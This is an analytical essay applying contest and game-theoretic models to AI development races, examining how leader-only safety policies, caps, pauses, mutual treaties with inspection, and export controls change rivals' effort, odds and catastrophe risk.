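Policies that make effort less productive work the same way. Thomas (2021), in *Notes on Tullock Lottery Contests with Direct and Covert Discrimination*, studies a handicap that reduces what the stronger side gets for its effort. The handicap doesn't change the ratio between the two sides' efforts, so if it raises one, it also raises the other. If a safety rule makes each unit A spends only 80 percent as effective as before, A's spending rises to 23.7 and B's to 11.8. If the rule makes each unit half as effective, the odds are even and A spends 25 and B 12.5, the most any such handicap can produce.

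A rule that slows the leader can increase total spending in the race while reducing total progress. Progress matters more than spending to someone worried about how soon dangerous systems arrive.

### How much the leader slows down

A rule may limit effort directly, for example by capping the computing power used in a training run. The next table shows how B responds when a cap applies only to A.

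| Cap on A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | A's chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No cap (A spends 22.2) | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 15 | 12.4 | 27.4 | 55% |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 50% |
| 5.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 3 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 14% |

As with the large cuts in effort described earlier, B's response reverses at a certain point. B works harder as the cap on A tightens to 12.5, then eases off, and below a cap of about 5.6 it works less than it did with no cap. Raising A's costs has the same turning points. B works hardest if A's costs double, and returns to its original effort of 11.1 if they quadruple.

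A very strict unilateral cap on the leader can therefore slow everyone down, including the laggard, but only by making the laggard the probable winner. That is a better objection to such a cap than the claim that the laggard will speed up.

Total effort falls at every step in the table, but this result depends on luck playing a large part in who wins. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that capping each lobbyist's spending can increase total spending. They model lobbying as an all-pay auction, a contest in which the side that spends more always wins. A cap that constrains the lobbyist with more at stake leads its rival to spend more.

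The effect can be large. In an all-pay auction where A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 50, each side has to randomize, since a predictable effort is easy to beat. A spends 25 on average and B spends 12.5. If a rule caps only A's spending at 40, B can guarantee a win by spending just over 40, for a profit of nearly 10, and it often does. A's average spending falls to 16, B's rises to 32, and the total rises from 37.5 to 48.

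Even the 25 percent cost increase backfires in this contest. If only the leader, A, faces higher costs, its average effort stays at 25, because that is the level that keeps B indifferent between its options. B, the laggard, is now less discouraged, so its average effort rises from 12.5 to 15.6.

*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) showed that the perverse effect of a cap doesn't carry over to the lottery contest. *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2023) similarly found that when a higher bid does not guarantee a win, a designer who wants as much total effort as possible should impose no cap. Whether a leader's restraint is mostly offset therefore depends on how reliably the developer that puts in more effort wins. If results in AI follow computing power very closely, the all-pay auction may be the better model, and the reassuring totals in the first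 table would not apply.

### What the laggard fears from losing

So far we have assumed that a safety policy changes only the cost of effort. But it should also make the leader's systems safer, and the laggard is exposed to the risks of those systems if it loses.

The value to B of winning rather than losing includes any harm B avoids by winning. Suppose B's value of 50 consists of a prize worth 40 and a harm of 10 that B suffers if A wins. (This split is invented for illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers.) If A's policy raises A's costs by 25 percent and also reduces that harm, the higher costs lower A's effort, which encourages B to work harder, but the smaller harm gives B less reason to win.

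| Harm to B if A wins | What winning is worth to B | A's effort | B's effort |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 (no reduction) | 50 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| 7.5 | 47.5 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 45 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| 0 | 40 | 17.8 | 8.9 |

If the policy cuts the harm by more than about a quarter, B works less than it did before the policy. If the policy removes the harm entirely, the efforts are the same as if B had adopted the policy too.

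This only works if B believes that the harm has fallen, so the leader, A, would have to show B evidence about safety that it might prefer to keep private. Testing can reduce the risk of an accident at A's data center, but not the risk that B ends up subordinate to a country or company that controls very capable AI. Better safety might even make that control more secure. If B mostly fears subordination, A's policy barely changes B's stake, and B still speeds up.

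The policy may also change A's stake. If A would suffer from an accident after winning, a safer system makes winning worth more to A. Suppose the policy raises A's value of winning from 100 to 110. After the cost increase, A's effective value is 88 instead of 80, and A makes 20.3 units of effort instead of 18.9. The leader therefore slows down less, and B's effort rises only to 11.6 units.

### A unilateral pause

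A full pause by the leader caps its new effort at zero. In the plain lottery contest, B could then win with almost no effort, so it would nearly stop working. That prediction is unrealistic for a research race, because a developer that pauses keeps what it has already built. Adding a head start for the leader to the model fixes this problem.

Suppose A's past work is worth 15 units, so it adds only 7.2 in equilibrium. If A pauses, B raises its effort from 11.1 to 12.4, and A's chance of winning falls from 67 to 55 percent. If A's past work is worth only 5 units, A adds 17.2 in equilibrium. Pausing then lowers B's effort from 11.1 to 10.8, but A's chance of winning falls from 67 to 32 percent. A leader that is well ahead can therefore pause and remain the favorite, though its rival speeds up, while a leader that is barely ahead becomes the underdog and its rival slows down slightly.

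A laggard's effort is only part of what determines its progress, since it also learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this part directly. A follower advances through its own research at rate $a$, and also closes a fraction $\delta$ of the capability gap each month by absorbing what the leader has discovered. When the leader halts, the gap $G_0$ starts to shrink and there is less and less to absorb. If $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up after

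$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months.

Gan takes two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that halted. The formula gives both numbers only if about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt comes from the leader's discoveries. By the time the follower has closed half the gap, its speed has fallen to 60 percent of what it was. To keep its earlier speed at that point, it would have to triple its own research, whereas B's effort in the contest with a head start of 15 rises by little more than a tenth.

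A pause could therefore make the laggard work harder yet progress more slowly. If the 80 percent figure is roughly right, I think this slowdown matters more than whether the laggard's effort rises or falls. But the figure is inferred from two judgments about a scenario, not measured, and the same formula gives 58 percent if the lead is eight months instead of six. Gan also fixes the follower's path in advance, so his follower can't respond to a pause by working harder.

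A leader can slow down only so much before it risks being overtaken. In Gan's model, a leader keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes the race first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls it "subversion" when it is rational for the frontrunner to pause and for the laggard to race.

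### A treaty that binds both sides

If both sides accept the 25 percent cost increase, each makes a fifth less effort but pays a quarter more per unit, so its spending doesn't change. The odds don't change either. Expected payoffs therefore stay at 44.4 and 5.6, and any reduction in risk leaves neither side worse off.

That makes the treaty attractive but not stable. If A secretly drops the policy while B keeps to it, A would raise its effort from 17.8 to 20.9 units and its payoff from 44.4 to 49.3. If B cheats instead, it would raise its effort from 8.9 to 12.0 units and its payoff from 5.6 to 8.1. B gains less than A in absolute terms, but its payoff rises by almost half.

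An equal percentage cut preserves the odds, but an equal ceiling does not. A common ceiling of 15 units binds only the leader, and the laggard speeds up to 12.4, just as it would under a cap on the leader alone. A ceiling of 10 binds both and makes the odds even. The leader would refuse it because its payoff would be only 40. The leader would accept a ceiling of 5, because its chance of winning is still even but it saves enough effort to raise its payoff to 45. If negotiators insist on equal ceilings, a very strict one may be easier for the leader to accept than a moderate one.

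Gan asks how long a mutual pause could last when each country can cheat. In his illustration, a country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it is the one that waits. A cheat that the other side catches in time falls back to the race. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent, because

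$$0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2 \approx 2.5.$$

Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a violation, though at this threshold an attempt would still succeed two times in three.

Inspectors have less time to discover cheating as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it would reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and faster, and in the main example the cost of inspection exceeds what a country gains from the agreement after 18.9 months. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year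 pause between the United States and China.

Gan acknowledges that these dates depend on invented payoffs. But the argument that freezing the gap in capability does not freeze the gap in time seems solid, as long as computing power keeps growing. A treaty could also try to limit that growth.

### Export controls on the laggard

Export controls on advanced chips raise the laggard's cost of effort without its consent. If they raise it by 25 percent and change nothing else, B's effort falls to 8.2 and A's falls to 20.4 (third row of the first table). In this model, the controls slow both sides and raise the leader's payoff from 44.4 to 51.0.

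They would also let the leader adopt a safety policy of its own without ending up worse off than it started. If A then accepts the same 25 percent increase in its costs, the efforts become 17.8 and 8.9 and A's payoff returns to its original 44.4. But nothing in the model makes the leader do this, and it could instead keep the extra 6.6 in payoff.

The conclusion fails if the controls make winning worth enough more to the laggard to offset its higher costs. A government cut off from foreign chips may decide that depending on anyone else's AI is too risky. If winning becomes worth 62.5 to B instead of 50, this exactly cancels the higher cost, and neither side changes its effort. If it becomes worth 70, B's effort rises to 12.9 and A's to 23.0, so both sides speed up. Anyone who expects export controls to slow a race is assuming that they raise the laggard's costs by a larger percentage than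 they raise the value it places on winning.

The rival's response here also depends on whether it is the favorite or the underdog. Suppose the country facing the controls is behind in technology but is the favorite because winning is worth 200 to it. The controls then lower its effort from 44.4 to 37.9, and the technology leader, which is the underdog, raises its effort from 22.2 to 23.7.

Gan treats controls as a way to gain time. In his model, the follower takes longer to catch up if it does less research of its own or has less access to the leader's discoveries. By the formula above, halving either would extend the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. Chip restrictions mainly affect the follower's own research, while better security at the leader's laboratories mainly affects what the follower can learn from the leader. Stronger security doesn't require the cooperation of the follower's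 suppliers, and it may provoke the follower less.

All three applications use models to show which facts would determine whether a rival speeds up or slows down. They are not evidence of how any government or company has responded.

### Why less effort need not mean more safety

Lower total effort delays the expected breakthrough. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough in any month is proportional to total effort, and the expected wait is 30 months with no policy. A policy on the leader alone extends the wait to 32.5 months, a policy on the laggard alone to 35, and a policy on both to 37.5.

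But a leader-only policy also raises the laggard's chance of winning, and the laggard may be less careful. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the risk of disaster is 10 percent if A wins and 20 percent if B wins. If A is favored two to one, the overall risk is 13.3 percent. If A's policy halves its own risk to 5 percent, the overall risk falls to 10.8 percent. It would have fallen to 10 percent if the odds hadn't moved, so the shift in odds cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

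A weak policy can do net harm. If it raises A's costs by 25 percent but only lowers A's risk from 10 to 9.5 percent, the overall risk rises to 13.5 percent. To make up for the shift in odds toward the laggard, the policy has to lower the leader's risk to 9.2 percent or less, a reduction of at least 8 percent from its original level. The required reduction is larger if the laggard is more reckless, and zero if both sides are equally careful.

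Gan finds a version of this in a model where timing also matters. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe, but raises the global probability of one if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the race, when systems are most capable. That is when the follower can catch up and become a second source of danger. Rules that spread the delay more evenly over time partly avoid this problem.

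The benefit of delay also depends on what happens after one country wins. In Gan's scenario, with a mutual pause of 24 months, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent if the danger from both programs ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because that country uses its AI defensively. The probability is 79 percent if each program stays dangerous until it finishes, even though both calculations assume the same pause and the same safety research during it.

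A policy's effect also depends on which work it cuts. In Gan's mutual pause, research on more capable models stops while safety research continues, and most of the benefit comes from that combination. A cap on all of a developer's computing power would reduce both kinds of work, and a developer under competitive pressure might well cut safety research first.

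## What do models of AI races say about leaders and laggards?

In the contests discussed so far, each side chooses only how much effort to make. Models of AI races usually also let each side choose how much danger to accept, and they include a disaster that harms both sides no matter who causes it. These additions can change how a laggard responds to the leader. Depending on the model and its parameter values, the laggard gives up, takes dangerous shortcuts, or slows down when the leader does.

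This literature largely goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its model, each team decides once how much care to take, and taking less care makes it faster. Competition leads teams to skimp on safety, especially when they are nearly level. Knowing more about a rival's progress can make this worse, though Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have since qualified that claim.

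### A laggard that cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. At any point a state can wait and learn more, deploy a fairly safe version, or deploy a more capable but more dangerous one. The dangerous version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

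In models of AI races, a laggard holds back if it is far behind the leader or only moderately hostile to it. A more hostile laggard that is closer to the leader cuts corners on safety.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster would lower the laggard's payoff by 400. The careful version has a 2 percent chance of causing one, and the reckless version a 10 percent chance. The table shows the laggard's chance of winning with each version and which version it prefers. The more hostile the two states are to each other, the bigger the difference in value between winning and losing.

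| Laggard's position | Waits | Careful version | Reckless version | Choice if winning is worth 100 | Choice if winning is worth 200 |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|:---|:---|
| Far behind | 0% | 1% | 4% | Wait | Wait |
| Somewhat behind | 10% | 15% | 40% | Wait | Reckless |
| Level | 30% | 50% | 60% | Careful | Careful |

A laggard that is somewhat behind is 30 percentage points more likely to win with the reckless version than by waiting. That gain is worth 30 to a moderately hostile laggard and 60 to a very hostile one. The expected loss from a disaster is 40, so only the very hostile laggard takes the risk.

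Catching up therefore has opposite effects on the two laggards. The moderately hostile one goes from waiting to deploying the careful version, so the risk it creates rises from zero to 2 percent. The very hostile one no longer needs the reckless version, so the risk it creates falls from 10 to 2 percent. Stafford and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the shared risk in their model. If they are right, a leader might make a very hostile laggard less dangerous by slowing down enough to let it catch up.

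### Safer technology can invite riskier use

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. According to Stafford and colleagues, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors are not yet deploying those technologies.

Suppose safety research cuts the reckless version's chance of disaster from 10 to 5 percent. The moderately hostile laggard that is somewhat behind used to wait, for an expected payoff of 10. The reckless version now gives it 40 minus 20, or 20, so it deploys that version, and the risk it creates rises from zero to 5 percent. The very hostile laggard was already using the reckless version, so the research halves the risk it creates.

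The harm is greatest when the research makes the reckless version just safe enough to use, at a 7.5 percent chance of disaster in this example. Further improvements reduce the risk again. Whether safety research backfires therefore depends on whether fear of an accident had been holding the laggard back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder form of risk compensation. In its model, three identical companies divide their computing power among serving customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. A disaster at any company destroys the value of all three. A company that reaches very capable AI before its rivals has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

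Gan chooses the model's numbers so that, without any rule, each company spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. The race then takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in disaster. Both of these figures come from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

Suppose a rule requires every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety. Companies respond by taking computing power away from customers and raising capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The risk falls to 54 percent, but it would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent. The extra research therefore cancels about a quarter of the rule's benefit.

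Companies speed up because less danger remains, so a month of delay now prevents less harm, while arriving a month earlier still improves the odds of winning the prize. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed. In the model, such audits can lower the risk of disaster but leave the incentive to race almost unchanged.

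### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Pausing means developing AI as safely as possible, so a state that pauses can still win. Racing is equivalent to having 0.15 more units of capability, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. They base this risk loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

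The odds follow the logistic curve that Hirshleifer used. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. If only the leader races, its effective lead is $\Delta + 0.15$. If only the laggard races, the effective lead is $\Delta - 0.15$. With a lead of 0.1 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader's chances are as follows.

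| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Leader pauses | 73% | 38% |
| Leader races | 92% | 73% |

Racing adds 19 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning if the laggard pauses and 35 points if the laggard races. Racing adds 35 points to the laggard's chance if the leader pauses, from 27 to 62 percent, but only 19 points if the leader races, from 8 to 27 percent. Looking only at the odds, the leader therefore has more reason to race when the laggard does, and the laggard has less reason to race when the leader does, which is the same pattern Dixit found for effort.

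The states also care about disaster, which can change their choices. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 and a safe loss is worth nothing, which is the most competitive case that Roussel and colleagues consider. The next table shows how much each state gains by racing instead of pausing, depending on how much a disaster would harm each state.

| Cost of disaster | Leader's gain if laggard pauses | Leader's gain if laggard races | Laggard's gain if leader pauses | Laggard's gain if leader races |
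|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 24 | 26 | 15 |
| 100 | −8 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| 300 | −36 | 7 | −2 | 12 |
| 500 | −64 | −4 | −21 | 10 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds", three of which appear in this table:

- **Preemption:** at a cost of 0 or 100, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too.
- **Trust:** at a cost of 300, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, but would race if it expected the other to race.
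- **Safe harmony:** at a cost of 500, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause as well.

The boundaries depend on how bad it is to lose. At this lead, if losing without a disaster is worth nothing, the laggard is willing to pause alongside the leader when the harm from a disaster exceeds 279. If losing without a disaster is worth 30, that threshold falls to 165.

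In the fourth world, subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. At this level of uncertainty, that requires a lead of more than about 0.13, so it can't happen with a lead of 0.1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the loss from a disaster is 200. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader still wins 62 percent of the time. Racing too would raise its chance to 88 percent, but also raise the probability of disaster from 6 to 15 percent. The leader prefers to pause, with an expected payoff of 51 instead of 45. The laggard prefers to race, with an expected payoff of 21 instead of 12. At this lead, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard to race for any disaster loss between about 135 and 356.

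The laggard in the example would race even if the leader raced too, so the leader's pause is not what makes it race. Against a racing leader, the laggard would expect to lose 20 by racing and 26 by pausing. More generally, the formulas in the paper's appendix rule out any laggard that would race against a pausing leader but pause against a racing one.

That is some reassurance for a leader considering a pause, but the model allows only two choices. A laggard that is already racing can't race harder, so the model rules out the small increase in effort that Dixit's result predicts.

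### Why a laggard might follow the leader

The table of gains also shows that if a disaster causes no loss, the laggard gains more from racing when the leader pauses than when the leader races. Once the loss exceeds about 131, the laggard gains more from racing when the leader races too. Racing is then a strategic complement for both states, like price cuts for the two filling stations.

This happens because the laggard's racing adds less danger when the leader is racing too. In the example with a lead of 0.1, if the leader pauses, the laggard raises the probability of disaster from zero to 9 percent by racing. If the leader races, the laggard raises it only from 14 to 15 percent. A laggard that fears a disaster therefore gains more from pausing when the leader also pauses.

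Dixit's result does not rule this out. The earlier proof that if one side responds to more rival effort by raising its own, the other responds by lowering its own, assumed that each side cares only about its own chance of winning and its own costs. The risk of a shared disaster gives each side another reason to care about what its rival does.

The same can happen in Gan's model, for a different reason. A disaster destroys whatever a company expects to earn. When a rival speeds up, the company's expected earnings fall, so it has less to lose from a disaster and more reason to take risks. Let $m$ be the value of the prize divided by the value of the business that a company keeps even without the prize. Gan's formulas imply that a rival's speed makes a company want to speed up if the company's chance of winning the prize is above

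$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+m}}.$$

If the prize is very small compared with the rest of the business, this threshold is close to one half, as in Dixit's result. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of the business, so the threshold is one third. In a race between two such companies with odds of 60 to 40, each would slow down if the other slowed down a little. With odds of 75 to 25, only the favorite would.

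In the lottery contest, a modest safety policy that only the leader adopts makes the laggard speed up a little. These two models suggest that a laggard with a fair chance of winning might instead slow down, if it shares the leader's fear of disaster. I find this plausible, but a laggard that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still speed up, as in the lottery contest.

### Can rivals keep to a slower pace?

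In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses a speed from zero to one at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, below one. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. The two companies have the same profit function, but one may start ahead.

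In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced company creates danger, so a laggard can race without adding any until it catches up. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the laggard races until it is level, while the leader slows down unless safety is too far behind. The leader therefore has to accept losing its lead. Once the companies are level, they advance together as fast as safety knowledge does.

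Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Each unit of capability raises a company's own profit at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at rate $\beta$, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. Compared with pacing, racing adds $1-g$ units of capability per unit of time. If both companies race, the extra capability raises each one's profit at rate $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If a company races while its rival's path stays fixed, the rate is $(1-g)\alpha$. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two rates with the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes the danger of racing:

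- Below the lower rate, racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium of this kind do level companies pace forever.
- Between the two rates, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
- Above the higher rate, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one example, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is one half, so the two rates are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is between them at 0.9. The leader is level with safety knowledge and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If both companies race forever, the leader's payoff is 0.345 times its initial rate of profit. If the leader instead slows down until the laggard catches up, the multiple is 0.370 if both then pace, but 0.340 if both then race.

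The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the laggard to hold back once they are level. The laggard races at full speed until then whether or not it will hold back afterward, so the leader cannot infer from the laggard's current speed what it will do after catching up. A leader that sees its rival racing could wrongly conclude that restraint is hopeless.

Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company whose progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the other numbers as before, pacing between level companies lasts only if the delay before progress becomes visible is less than about 0.61 units of time, which is enough to build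 a hidden lead of 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten this delay.

A leader can also bargain with the laggard. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the laggard give up one kind of technology in return for a share of the leader's other discoveries. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons receive such help and promise not to build them.

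Paying the laggard to stop racing would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. After a single payment, the laggard can resume racing. If the leader pays in installments, it can stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

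Stafford and Trager find that when winning is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is very far ahead has little reason to offer the laggard a deal, and a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up. A safety policy that changes the gap could therefore make a deal possible or impossible.

Gan considers what would happen if all companies published their capability research immediately. Each company's research would then advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead, and they would choose the pace that is best for them as a group. Real companies would fall short of this because they publish late and keep some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published research.

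### Models in which nobody is behind

Several models start with equal rivals, so they can't show whether a safety policy affects leaders and laggards differently. Gan's three companies, for example, are identical, so the numerical results show only how much competition speeds up a race. If all three followed one rule chosen to maximize their combined payoff, the race would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of disaster would be 6 percent instead of 75.

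If only one company adopts that slower pace, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power that they use for research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of disaster falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule. The rivals slow down because the restrained company has almost dropped out of the race, which leaves each of them with nearly an even chance of winning the prize, well above the threshold of one third. This isn't evidence of how a leader responds to a laggard, because the three companies were equal competitors before one slowed down.

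*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Putting more resources into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

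Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve AGI. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives on one side of the critical size and less dangerous on the other. The comparison is between industries with different structures, so it doesn't predict what happens when only the leader or only the laggard becomes more careful.

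*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two symmetric players whose safety knowledge grows at the same rate. It can help explain why equal rivals might rush, but it has no leader or laggard, so it can't show how their responses might differ.

### Effort and risk are different choices

In Dixit's model, the underdog backs off when the favorite works harder, while the hostile laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gambles when it is behind. These findings are compatible because the first is about effort and the second is about risk, and a developer can work less while taking more risks. Effort uses up the same resources whether a developer wins or loses. A gamble may use few resources at first, and if it goes wrong, the rival and everyone else share the harm.

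Suppose each side's result is its effort plus luck. The difference in luck between the two sides follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The laggard can add one unit of effort or adopt a risky approach that doubles the standard deviation to 20 without changing its average result. The table shows how many percentage points each choice adds to the laggard's chance of winning.

| Leader's advantage | Laggard's chance | Gain from one more unit of effort | Gain from the risky approach |
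|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 31% | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 16% | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 15 | 7% | 1.4 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 6.5 |

If the leader works harder and its advantage grows from 10 to 15, the laggard gains less from effort but slightly more from gambling, so it has a reason to cut its spending and take more risks. If the advantage grows to 30, gambling also becomes much less useful, and a laggard that fears a disaster may abandon both.

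A slowdown by the leader has the opposite effects. If its advantage shrinks from 15 to 5, the laggard has more reason to work hard and less reason to gamble. If the advantage shrinks from 30 to 15, the laggard has more reason to work hard and more reason to gamble. A leader that is far ahead could therefore encourage the laggard to make a reckless attempt to catch up if it gives up only part of its lead. The laboratory AI race described earlier produced only weak evidence that falling behind makes people take risks, so it isn't clear how strong these incentives are in practice.

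The choices of effort and risk also affect each other. When the leader's advantage is 30, one more unit of effort raises the laggard's chance of winning by only 0.05 percentage points, but by 0.7 points if the laggard has already adopted the risky approach. A dangerous shortcut can therefore keep a developer in a race it would otherwise leave.

Some shortcuts work more like extra effort than like a gamble. Skipping a safety test may save time, as racing does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The time saved improves the laggard's odds as extra effort would, but it raises the risk of disaster instead of the laggard's spending. The laggard's development could then become faster and more dangerous while its spending stays the same or even falls. A regulator who wants to know how a laggard has responded to a leader's safety policy would therefore have to check which tests the laggard still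 runs, as well as how much computing power it buys.

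## Is there a favorite when many developers compete, and is there one in AI?

When more than two developers compete, even the most likely winner can have less than a 50% chance. It then responds to its rivals' extra effort as an underdog does, by reducing its own. Individual AI companies are probably in this position, although a race between two national blocs could have a favorite and an underdog.

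### One side against the whole field

Gama and Rietzke extend Dixit's result by comparing each side with all of its rivals together. Let $f$ be one side's impact, $H$ the total impact of its rivals, and $R$ the constant that allows for the possibility that nobody wins. The side's probability of winning is

$$p = \frac{f}{f+H+R}.$$

The same steps as in the two-sided contest show how the rivals' impact changes the side's gain from its own effort:

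$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x\,\partial H} = f'\,\frac{f-H-R}{(f+H+R)^3}.$$

Effort is therefore a complement for a side only if its own impact exceeds the total impact of its rivals plus $R$, or equivalently, if its probability of winning is above one half. Such a side is an odds-on favorite. A contest can have at most one, and if it has none, effort is a substitute for every side.

Among three or more equal rivals, nobody can be an odds-on favorite. Gama and Rietzke show that when another equal rival joins, the existing rivals each make the same effort or less. Total effort still rises if returns to effort are constant or diminishing. It can fall if returns are strongly increasing and there is a chance that nobody wins, because with more rivals, each works on too small a scale to benefit from those returns.

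### Three developers and no favorite

Suppose A, B and C compete in a lottery contest with effective values of 100, 90 and 80. Write $X$ for total effort. Each side adds effort until its next unit is worth exactly 1, which means that

$$p_i = 1-\frac{X}{V_i}.$$

The probabilities sum to one, so with $n$ active sides

$$X = \frac{n-1}{\sum 1/V_i}.$$

Here $X$ is 59.5. The last column of the table shows how each developer would respond if its rivals together added one unit.

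| Developer | Value | Effort | Chance of winning | Response to one more unit |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 24.1 | 40% | −0.16 |
| B | 90 | 20.2 | 34% | −0.24 |
| C | 80 | 15.2 | 26% | −0.33 |

A is the strongest developer, but its 24.1 units of effort are fewer than its rivals' combined 35.4, so it too reduces its effort when a rival increases its own. A would become an odds-on favorite only if it valued winning at more than about 127. If it's possible that nobody wins, with $R$ at 15, that threshold rises to about 145.

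The next table gives the general requirement for a side that faces several equal rivals, with $R$ at zero. The middle column shows how often the side would have to win against each rival alone, at the same efforts, and holds in any logit contest. The last column shows how many times as much the side must value winning as each rival does, and applies to the lottery contest.

| Number of equal rivals | Chance needed against each one | Value needed, relative to each one |
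|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.75 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.89 |

The required value never exceeds twice a rival's, however many rivals there are, because each rival in a crowded field makes less effort.

### A safety policy in a crowded field

Without an odds-on favorite, a small slowdown by any developer speeds up all the others. In the two-sided contest, by contrast, raising only the underdog's costs slowed the favorite too. The table shows what happens when one of the three developers faces the same 25 percent cost increase, and the last column shows how much of that developer's slowdown its rivals offset.

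| Who adopts the policy | A's effort | B's effort | C's effort | Total effort | Share offset |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 24.1 | 20.2 | 15.2 | 59.5 | |
| A only | 17.0 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 55.4 | 42% |
| B only | 24.8 | 13.0 | 17.2 | 55.0 | 37% |
| C only | 24.8 | 21.5 | 8.1 | 54.4 | 29% |
| All three | 19.3 | 16.1 | 12.2 | 47.6 | |

Total effort still falls in every case. But rivals make up for 42 percent of A's cut, compared with about a fifth when A faced a single underdog. A's chance of winning also falls further, from 40 to 31 percent.

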